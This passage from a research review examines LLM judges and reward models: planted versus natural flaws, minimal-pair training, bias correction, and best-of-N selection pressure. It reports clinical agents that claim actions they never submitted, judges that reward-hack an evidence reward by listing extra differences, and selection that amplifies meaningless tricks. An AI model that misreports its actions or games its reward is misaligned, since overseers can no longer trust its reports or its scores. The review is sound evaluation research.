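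In the RaTE-Eval dataset, the total number of errors that GPT-4.1 mini found as the judge of real candidate reports had a tau of only 0.20 with the experts' overall scores. In the same dataset, the same prompting method gave 0.91 for planted false findings. These figures measure different things, since an overall score depends on more than the number of errors. But they show that a judge can count planted errors almost perfectly even when its error counts are a poor guide to the quality of real reports.

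The planted set had only two types of error, so it also missed a weakness on rarer types, such as a wrong location or severity. On the errors of these types that experts marked in RadEval, agreement was between 0.26 and 0.47. The planted set did show that judges undercount omissions when a report has several, which is harder to isolate in real reports.

### Errors by clinical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* has data on both planted and natural errors, but its judges assessed only the planted ones. The study copied correct runs by agents that look up records and place orders in a simulated hospital system, then planted one of eight types of fault in each copy. Six judges assessed the originals and the faulty copies separately.

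By majority vote, the judges caught every wrong dose and every wrong patient but only 35% of cases in which the agent misreported a clinical value. The overall detection rate of 87% therefore depends on how many faults of each type the study included. Most types had 60 examples, while wrong doses had 18, and these counts were not chosen to match how often agents make each error.

To look for natural errors, the study applied the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules to 1,260 unmodified runs. A quarter of the runs broke at least one rule, most often because the agent skipped a laboratory check, placed an incorrect order, or reported an action it never submitted. Of the 587 runs that passed the grader, the rules flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the test result that would justify that decision.

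The planted fault most similar to the nine natural errors was a laboratory check removed from a run in which the agent did place an order. The judges caught 95% of these faults by majority vote, but a missing check may be easier to overlook when no order follows it. The study leaves testing judges on natural errors to future work, so it does not establish whether they would have caught the nine.

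Real errors are also much rarer than the faulty halves of flaw pairs. If a share p of runs are faulty, and a judge has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of its warnings that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If half of all runs were faulty, over 90% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. By the study's calculation, that share would fall to 63% if 5% of runs were faulty and to 25% if 1% were. A judge whose false-alarm rate looks negligible in a pair test can therefore give mostly false warnings in real use when faults are rare.

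### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers have studied the same problem for longer, because mutation testing assumes that tests that catch artificial faults also catch real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated about 230,000 mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of the programs.

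Just and colleagues found that for 73% of the real faults they studied, a test that exposed the fault also caught at least one mutant that the existing tests had missed. Some of the remaining 27% needed only better rules for making mutants, but for 17% of all the faults, they found no suitable rule. Most of those involved a wrong algorithm or code that should not have been there, which a small change to a correct program does not reproduce. Flaw pairs for judges probably have a similar gap, since a minimal edit can break one step of an argument but cannot easily turn a good approach into a bad one.

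Test sets that caught a larger share of mutants were also more likely to catch the real fault, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. It held when Just and colleagues controlled for how much of the program's code each set ran. However, they did not control for the number of tests, and larger sets tend to catch more faults of every kind.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for the number of tests in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using real faults in Java and C programs. When the number of tests varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between about 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Still, where the improvement was statistically significant, the 10% of sets that caught the most mutants were more likely than average to catch the real fault, by 11 percentage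 points for the Java programs and 46 for the C ones. Improving tests until they catch nearly all mutants can therefore be worthwhile, even though a moderate difference in scores predicts little.

McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real and inserted ones. Detection rates for planted and real flaws could therefore correlate strongly across judges simply because some judges flag more of everything. A fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate fixed, as Papadakis and colleagues held the number of tests fixed.

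How hard planted faults are to detect also depends on who plants them. Both software studies cite earlier work by Andrews and colleagues, who found that faults inserted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones, and that simple mutants were a better match. CriticGPT's contractors also produced unusually hard bugs. But the errors that Wu, Kapur and colleagues planted with a program were easier than natural ones, so planted errors can be either harder or easier than real ones.

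### Close and distant pairs in rankings

Even a representative planted flaw may matter little to the judge's eventual use. When a judge compares many answers to produce a ranking, its mistakes on some pairs do more harm than on others. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differ in quality by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly Δ:

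ln sigmoid(Δ) − ln sigmoid(−Δ) = Δ

At Δ = 0.1, the better answer should win 52% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is hardly surprising. At Δ = 3, the better answer should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is strong evidence of a mistake. Random errors on close pairs also tend to average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs move good and bad answers towards the middle of the ranking.

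In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave every judge the same 60% agreement with human verdicts and varied only where the disagreements fell. A judge's ranking got worse as more of its disagreements fell on distant pairs, which its overall agreement with people could not show.

They then tested six small judges on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability and 200 graded student essays. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often it kept its verdict. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. For the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest pairs of school texts, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings were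 about equally accurate.

These results come from small judges and educational texts, and they measure consistency rather than accuracy on individual pairs. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare systems of nearly equal quality.

Their argument concerns differences in quality. The two texts in a flaw pair can be nearly identical in wording but far apart in quality, as when one changed digit makes a drug dose ten times too high. Failing that pair is a serious error, while failing a pair where one text lacks a single secondary detail may barely affect a ranking. A benchmark that counts both failures equally is a poor measure of how well a judge ranks systems, so testers should report results by the severity of the flaw.

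When a model is trained on a judge's scores, however, the answers competing for reward often come from the same model and are close in quality. Training can amplify a small but consistent preference, as it did with replies that opened with "Okay". In a ranking, errors on close pairs average out only if they are random.

### Which uses are justified

The comparisons best support using planted flaws to find particular defects in a judge. In the clinical study, MedGemma 27B, a medically trained judge, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. That is a reason to fix or replace it, whatever share of real errors are overdoses. The same study supports using planted flaws to decide what information a judge needs. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer could not detect a skipped check that left the answer unchanged, and they would miss a real skipped check for the same reason.

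Planted flaws are less dependable for choosing between judges. CriticGPT's results suggest that progress on planted bugs usually carries over to natural ones, but also that a critic trained on planted bugs can neglect other errors. A comparison is more convincing if the judges have similar false-alarm rates and none was trained on flaws from the same source as the test flaws.

None of these studies justifies assuming that a judge will catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. To estimate the rate for real errors, testers need experts to check a random sample of ordinary outputs, including those the judge didn't flag. The sample will usually contain too few errors to show which types the judge misses, so planted flaws are still useful for that.

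## Judges trained on pairs and tested on fixed benchmarks

CriticGPT showed that planted flaws can be useful in training even when a judge's success at catching them is a poor guide to how often it catches real errors. Several other studies have trained judges with edited or deliberately worse answers and measured their accuracy on fixed sets of questions. Most found a gain, but showing that it came from using minimal pairs would require a comparison with a second judge trained on the same amount of less closely matched data.

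### An opposite answer for every training item

CPA, the method of Zangooei and colleagues, starts from pointwise data. Each item has a prompt, an answer, a criterion and a label for whether the answer meets the criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second answer to the same prompt, intended to get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two answers in both orders, and CPA accepts the pair only if DeepSeek-R1 picks the intended answer both times. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Based on the training set sizes, about 91% of items ended up with an accepted pair.

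Each accepted pair becomes two training examples, one for each order. The judge, Qwen3-8B, writes a rationale before its verdict, and the researchers keep two rationales that led to the right label for each original item, so each item also becomes two examples. The judge trains on the pairs and the original items together, but in the test it assesses only single answers.

Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate version of the judge for each of six criteria. The table gives macro-F1 scores (out of 100), which combine how well a judge identifies answers that meet the criterion with how well it identifies those that don't.

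| Criterion | Untrained | Pointwise only | Pairs only | Merged | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No invented facts | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool inputs | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
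| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Judges trained only on pairs did barely better than untrained ones. This makes sense, because a judge can learn which of two answers is better without learning where to draw the line between passing and failing. The pairs helped only when combined with pointwise examples, which show where that line is.

CPA also beat merging separately trained judges, but merging scored lower on average than pointwise training alone, so CPA's 2.5-point gain over pointwise training is more informative.

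The comparison with larger models provides little evidence about whether training on pairs helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three models that judged the same answers without training on these datasets, averaged 78.6. Pointwise training alone put Qwen3-8B more than nine points ahead of Gemini, so most of CPA's 11.8-point lead came from ordinary training on the datasets' labels.

### Other explanations for CPA's gain

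Across the six criteria, the pointwise judges trained on 6,872 examples and the CPA judges on 13,156. Both went through their data four times, so the CPA judges also had nearly twice as many updates. Zangooei and colleagues did not train a judge on an equal number of extra pointwise items, or on pairs of ordinary answers with opposite labels. They also did not add the new answers as separate pointwise items, which would have shown whether the judge needed to see them in pairs.

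The new answers also brought in information from two much larger models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an example of what meets or violates each criterion, and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed the example's label. A small judge could learn from such examples in any format. Some of the pairs are also not minimal, such as the one with the refusal to explain pickpocketing.

The gain on factual correctness may also be inflated by overlap between the training and test data. The items come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. The researchers split these items at random, so a question's correct answer could be in the training set and its incorrect answer in the test set. When CPA wrote an incorrect answer for such a training item, it may well have repeated the misconception in the test set. Scores on the other five criteria still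 rose by 2.4 points on average.

Each condition had only one training run. The researchers repeated the judging ten times, which measures random variation in a trained judge's verdicts but not variation between training runs. On harmful content, the one-point gain is about the size of the variation between repeats.

CPA also tested each judge on the criterion and dataset it was trained on. It therefore shows that training on an opposite answer for each item can improve a specialised judge, but not whether the judge would recognise a new kind of flaw.

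### Measuring and reducing five biases

CPA is meant to help a judge notice flaws. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, where a judge reacts to something that deserves little or no credit. It studies five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

For each bias, GPT-4o made 100 pairs of answers using RATE's double rewriting. The judge and three people each chose between the two answers in every pair, and the people's majority vote counted as the human choice.

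The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the judge and the human majority disagree. Suppose the human majority prefers the longer version in 34 of 100 pairs and the judge prefers it in 60. The gap in skew is 26 points, but miscalibration could be anything from 26% to 94%, depending on how many pairs there are in which both prefer the longer version.

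People sometimes preferred responses with these features, so the goal was not a skew of zero. For example, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did, and the models' skew towards lists was 89.5%. On length, the four reward models had an average skew of 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. On jargon, it was 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. Three prompted judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

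The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from the reward models' training set, when only one answer used a list, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People's preference for jargon was slight, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated it.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered rejected one. They used 500 to 1,000 such comparisons per feature, and added 250 ordinary examples for lists and for jargon.

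These training pairs are not minimal, because the two answers already differed in quality before the edit added another difference. Jargon appears only in the losing answer, so the pairs teach the reward model to penalise it, whereas a neutral pair would teach the model to give it no weight. This can overcorrect, since people sometimes like jargon.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The changes varied considerably between features:

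| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It may have risen for lists and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because before training the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less.

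The models may also have learned to choose jargon less often without learning when it is appropriate. In a version trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%. Miscalibration fell by 15.1 points, but the drop in skew alone would have reduced it by about 14 points if the model's choices had been unrelated to people's both before and after training.

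General accuracy, as measured by RewardBench, hardly changed after training on one feature and fell by only about 0.9% on average after training on three. GPT-4o produced both the training edits and the test pairs, mostly from the same instructions. The study reports no test of whether training against one bias reduces another, and it includes no comparison with a reward model given the same amount of extra training on unedited comparisons.

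### Separating length from content

Of the three biases whose skew this training reduced, length is the one on which its effect was least certain. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used far more data to target length bias alone. It started with 50,000 comparisons in which people or automated judges had preferred the longer answer, then used GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of edit. One changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. The other changed its content but kept its length about the same, for example by removing details or substituting information.

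The researchers used the length edits to find comparisons in which length might have decided the verdict. Suppose a reward model ranks a long answer A above a short answer B. If it ranks B higher once A has been cut to B's length, the verdict has flipped. They treated a comparison as biased if more than half of its edits flipped the verdict, and 47% met this test.

The training set then included the shortened A against B, with B labelled as better. It also included a flaw pair, made up of A and a version of A with the same length but worse content. The full set had about 412,000 comparisons.

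The labels on the shortened answers are questionable. If a reward model scores answers by adding points for content and length, its preference will flip to B only when it already scores B's content higher. The new label therefore repeats the model's content scores, even though the original label favoured A. The preference could also flip because shortening A removed something useful.

The study's results look better than they are. The table compares the original 3-billion-parameter reward model with the same model after training on the edits. ODIN is an earlier method that scores length and content separately. The last column gives accuracy on human comparisons in which the preferred answer was much shorter.

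| Reward model | RewardBench average | Chat | Safety | Preferred answer much shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6% | 71.8% | 33.4% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 49.9% | 51.4% | 46.3% |
| Trained on the edits | 50.6% | 49.1% | 52.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on the edits reduced length bias without harming general performance. But guessing would get 50% in every column. The original model did well on chat and badly on safety, and training moved both results to about the level of guessing. Accuracy on the comparisons with short winners nearly doubled, but only to a level that guessing would match. The edits evidently removed most of the preference for length, but there is little sign in these benchmarks that a preference for better content replaced it.

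A language model trained with rewards from the corrected judge nevertheless did better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 7B was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the other model, and its answers were little more than half as long. The corrected judge may have learned something about content that RewardBench did not detect, or removing the reward for padding may have been enough to explain the improvement.

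### Edits used to weight ordinary comparisons

An edit can also guide training without becoming a training example. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to set how much a reward model learns from each ordinary comparison. If removing the headings from the preferred answer greatly changes its lead over the other answer, the model was probably relying on the headings, so that comparison gets less weight.

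A program makes the edits in advance by removing formatting, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. In mathematics and code, an edit must also preserve every number. During training, the current model scores the original and edited versions of the preferred answer, and the weight of the comparison is

max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, plus a penalty for the share of edits that make the preferred answer score lower than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, a lead of 0.5. If removing the headings lowers the preferred answer's score to 1.8, the lead changes by 0.2 and the weight is 0.8. If it lowers the score to 1.2, the lead changes by 0.8, and because the preferred answer now scores lower than the rejected one, the penalty brings the weight below 0.2.

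Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on the same human comparisons with and without these weights:

| Model and training | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

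The largest gains were on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting than the correct one. The method's edits target these features. The gain on normal comparisons, where the two answers have the same style, is more encouraging because a preference for formatting is less likely to explain the original errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, though, the gains outside RM-Bench were below one point.

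Both versions used the same comparisons, so extra data cannot explain the improvement, but part of it may come from ignoring bad labels. According to the published formula, an edited answer incurs the penalty whenever it scores below the rejected answer, even if the original did too. A comparison that the model already ranks against its label therefore loses weight even when the edit changes nothing, and some of those labels are probably wrong. A version that reduced the weight of such comparisons without using edits would help test this explanation.

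The researchers also tried training directly on the edited answers, each paired with the original rejected answer. With a small weight on this extra training, the 4B model's RM-Bench score fell from 73.1 to 72.6, and with a larger weight, to 71.8. Both scores were still above the 69.0 from ordinary training. The result is not evidence against neutral pairs, because the answers in these pairs differ in much more than style and so the pairs are not minimal.

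It mattered more when the edits were used. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the RM-Bench score was 66.4, lower than with no weights. Updating the weights throughout training gave the score of 73.1. A judge's biases change as it learns, so pairs chosen in advance may target biases it doesn't have yet and miss those it acquires later.

### Worse answers that are not edits

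An answer can be worse than another in a known way without being a near copy of it. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B as a pairwise judge without human preference labels. For each of about 20,000 instructions, a language model wrote an ordinary answer. It then wrote a related but different instruction and a good answer to that one, which should be a bad answer to the original.

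The judge assessed each pair up to 15 times. For each pair, the researchers kept one assessment that chose the intended winner, and they discarded the pair if there wasn't one. They trained the judge on the remaining pairs and their kept assessments, then repeated the process with the improved judge. Its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and to 88.3 after five. The same model trained on human-labelled comparisons scored 87.0.

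The judge's score improved most on Chat-Hard, from 58.9 to 84.2. Many Chat-Hard pairs come from LLMBar and, as in the training pairs, include an answer to a slightly different instruction, so the judge may have learned to spot that flaw especially well. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences between ordinary answers, its agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

Wang and colleagues also compared training data from different sources, which gives some evidence about transfer. The table shows accuracy on three parts of RewardBench after one round.

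| Training pairs | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Correct and incorrect mathematics solutions | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Human preferences about harmful answers | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Altered instructions, coding | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Altered instructions, reasoning | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

Training a judge on mathematics pairs raised its accuracy on safety by ten points, possibly because it developed a better general habit of comparing answers before choosing. But neither this training nor training on pairs with altered coding instructions improved accuracy on Chat-Hard, even though the coding pairs were made by the same method as the reasoning pairs. The topic of the training pairs evidently mattered as well as the way they were made.

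In another comparison, the researchers replaced the altered-instruction method with a direct request for a bad answer. With the same instructions, the RewardBench score after one round was 80.7 for direct requests and 83.8 for altered instructions. A direct request may produce errors too obvious for the judge to learn much from, whereas a good answer to the wrong question is still well written. The method of making the worse answer affected the score, but neither method produces minimal edits.

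### Learning which differences matter

A developer can train a judge to set irrelevant differences aside instead of editing them away. Chen and colleagues trained a judge, RightDiff, that lists the differences between two answers and labels each one as material or immaterial. For example, a factual error is material, but extra length usually isn't. RightDiff turns the material differences into a short set of criteria, applies the criteria to both answers and then gives its verdict.

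A much larger Qwen model wrote the example judgments. It wrote the criteria from the instruction and the list of differences, without access to the answers. This made it harder to invent criteria that favoured an answer it had already picked. Chen and colleagues trained the judge on 50,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that the judge got right only some of the time.

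The reward in this second stage was zero for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, it was the share of points in a reference list that the judge had also found, as assessed by another model. If the judge fully matched two of four points, the reward was 0.5. The next table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter judge. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts reached without the right evidence.

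| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewards for the verdict | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then rewards for verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score, which depends more on ignoring style. It also nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts that lacked proper support. A judge trained on the same comparisons could therefore learn either a useful distinction or a shortcut, depending on what was rewarded. With minimal pairs, a judge may likewise choose the original because it noticed signs of editing in the copy. If it were rewarded for naming the planted flaw, it would gain less from that shortcut.

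The judge could also exploit the reward for evidence. When the researchers removed the limit on how many claims could count, it listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and its RM-Bench score fell to 75.2.

RightDiff scored 76.1 on RM-Bench, but its lead over other judges is less impressive than it looks. The proprietary models it was compared with were all from 2024, and on RewardBench it scored 86.1, below GPT-4o (86.7) and ArmoRM (90.4), a reward model also from 2024. DynaCF's 8B model, which is also based on Qwen3 but writes no reasons, scored 74.2 on RM-Bench and 87.5 on RewardBench. The two methods used different training data, so we can't tell from these scores how much listing differences helped RightDiff.

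RightDiff learned from constructed pairs as well as naturally occurring ones. One of its four data sources consists of programs with planted bugs and their corrected versions, stripped of comments that might reveal the bug. Chen and colleagues do not report results without that source, so its contribution is unknown.

### Which comparisons isolate the effect of minimal pairs

The next table sets out which comparisons each study made.

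| Study | New types of flaw or bias | Equal amounts of data | More and less minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangooei and colleagues (CPA) | No | No | No |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues (DynaCF) | Partly, through general benchmarks | Yes, with and without weights | No |
| Wang and colleagues (Self-Taught Evaluators) | Partly, from mathematics to safety | Same instructions for two kinds of worse answer | No |
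| Chen and colleagues (RightDiff) | Partly, through general benchmarks | Yes, for different rewards | No |

General benchmarks only partly test whether a judge can detect new flaws, because nobody checked which of the benchmarks' errors also appeared in the training data. A stricter test would leave one type of flaw, such as false citations, out of the training data and then measure how well the judge detects it. Joshi and He ran this kind of test on text classifiers, but none of these six studies ran one on a judge.

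When Wu and colleagues trained models on paraphrases, the benefit extended to other harmless changes, but a model that is stable under new kinds of rewording may still miss new kinds of error.

CPA's data would allow a direct test of minimality. A developer could train four judges on the same original items and add an equal number of examples to each:

- new ordinary items with pointwise labels
- CPA's opposite answers as separate pointwise items
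- pairs of independently written answers with opposite labels
- pairs in which one answer is a minimal edit of the other

If the judge trained on answers with opposite labels beat the one trained on new ordinary items, having both labels for the same prompt would be useful in itself. If minimal edits beat independently written answers, the benefit would come from keeping the rest of the answer fixed. Each judge would need several training runs, since a difference of two or three points could otherwise be luck. The test would need to include natural errors and types of planted flaw that none of the judges had seen.

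## Pair-trained judges when a model is optimised against them

When a judge's scores are used to select answers or train a model, an error too rare to matter on a fixed benchmark can determine most of the outcomes.

### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick, such as a stock phrase, that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose also that a judge ranks every answer with the trick above every answer without it, and otherwise always picks the better answer. About 2% of randomly drawn pairs have the trick in exactly one answer, and the judge gets half of those right by luck, so its accuracy is 99%. But when the same judge picks the best of 32 answers, it chooses one with the trick 27.5% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 32 contains it.

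The usual measure of how hard selection pushes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each selected answer, and averages over those answers. If a share u of the model's answers score below a given answer, best-of-N makes that answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely, because the other N − 1 samples all have to score lower. The average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/N, so, if no answers tie,

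divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last column of the table applies to the invented judge above.

| N | Divergence (nats) | Selected answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 7.7% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 27.5% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Best-of-32 sampling can never make an answer more than 32 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its steps compound. If each of 200 steps raised the odds of a habit by 5%, the odds would grow about 17,000-fold. A habit that began in one answer in 10,000 would then appear in 63% of answers.

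A judge that holds up under best-of-32 has passed a fairly mild test, because training can produce shifts that best-of-32 cannot. Baldo and colleagues measured one such shift over 200 steps of training on creative writing. The share of reasoning traces in which the model named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model scored only the finished story.

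### Edited answers and borrowed answers

Crome's theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes, but the method has been tested in more experiments than most ways of training judges on pairs. Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash edited the answers, either worsening the preferred one in one of five qualities or improving the rejected one. The edited answer is better in some pairs and worse in others, so a judge can't reliably pick the better answer by looking for signs of editing.

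The edits are only roughly minimal. In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. To improve the rejected answer's accuracy, Gemini added explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat and why darker surfaces absorb more of it. The new version is longer as well as more informative, so the pair could also teach a judge to prefer longer answers.

The ties under irrelevant questions are there to counter such side effects. One of them puts two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a 17th-century comedy, under a question about programming for two types of serial port. The loss for an ordinary comparison or a flaw pair is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. For a tie with a score difference of d, it is

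−½ × [ln sigmoid(d) + ln sigmoid(−d)]

Both kinds of example have the same weight in training, so the average loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69. It rises to 0.81 at d = 1 and 1.55 at d = 3.

The main rival to Crome, *RRM* (robust reward model), also uses ties, but without editing any answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) were concerned that a judge can often predict the winner without reading the prompt, so they borrowed answers from other prompts. Each prompt gets four borrowed answers, taken from two other comparisons in the dataset. Both of the prompt's own answers should beat all four, which gives eight new comparisons, and the six possible pairs of borrowed answers count as ties.

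A long, well-formatted answer now wins under its own prompt and loses under other prompts, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner. RRM needs no list of biases or editing model, but its pairs are far from minimal, because an on-topic answer and an off-topic one differ in almost everything. These pairs train the judge to check whether an answer fits the question and do little to train it to find mistakes in a relevant answer.

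Both methods discard most of the new examples that an ordinary judge already handles well. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, both ended up with roughly 3.5 times as much training data as the plain judge, so neither had an advantage over the other in the amount of data. However, Crome, unlike RRM, benefits from Gemini's knowledge.

### Results before any selection

The table shows the accuracy of judges based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs. The UltraFeedback column gives their accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source.

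| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 74.6% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
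| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 69.8% |

On held-out data from UltraFeedback, the training source, Crome did slightly worse than the plain judge. A developer who tested only on that data would have seen no reason to use Crome.

On reWordBench, which applies harmless changes to RewardBench, the pairwise Crome judge beat both alternatives on 21 of 23 changes. It led RRM by 8.0 points on the changed questions and 5.3 on the unchanged ones, so about two-thirds of its lead was present without the changes. The researchers rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original was not public.

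Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three of six comparisons across different base models and formats, by up to 3.3 points. RRM probably does well there because the losing answers in its training pairs were written for other prompts, and many Chat-Hard pairs contain a subtler mismatch of the same kind.

Crome's results also depend on which model does the editing. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B as editor, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That seems reasonable, but the size of the drop suggests that the editor contributes a good deal.

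The judge trained on flaw pairs without neutral pairs did worse than every version trained with some kind of neutral pair. On RewardBench, the best neutral pairs were answers matched with an irrelevant question and labelled as ties. On reWordBench, the best came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. The benefit of neutral pairs agrees with the prediction from linear models that training on flaw pairs does not remove a judge's preference for length.

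### Results under best-of-N selection

For the main test of selection, Gemma 2 9B wrote N answers to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Each pairwise judge picked a winner by comparing the first answer with the second, the better of those with the third, and so on. GPT-4 then compared the judges' picks. At N = 32, it preferred Crome's in 44.8% of cases and the plain judge's in 21.9%.

| N | Crome's pick wins | Plain judge's pick wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided cases |
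|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

The last column, calculated from Srivastava and colleagues' results, shows that Crome won two-thirds of the decided cases against the plain judge at every N. Its overall win rate rose with N because there were fewer ties, presumably since two judges are less likely to pick the same answer from 32 than from four. This is evidence against Srivastava and colleagues' argument that Crome's steady gains show that it resists rare biases, which mostly turn up in large samples. If such biases had misled the plain judge more often as N rose, Crome's share of decided cases should have risen too. Crome also won 66–67% of decided cases against RRM at every N.

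Crome is thus the better selector here, but there is no sign that its advantage grows with pressure. Crome's picks were also correct more often than those of either alternative across the values of N on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where a known answer replaces GPT-4's opinion.

The effect of optimisation pressure is easier to see on harmful prompts. The table shows how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request in WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark.

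| N | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
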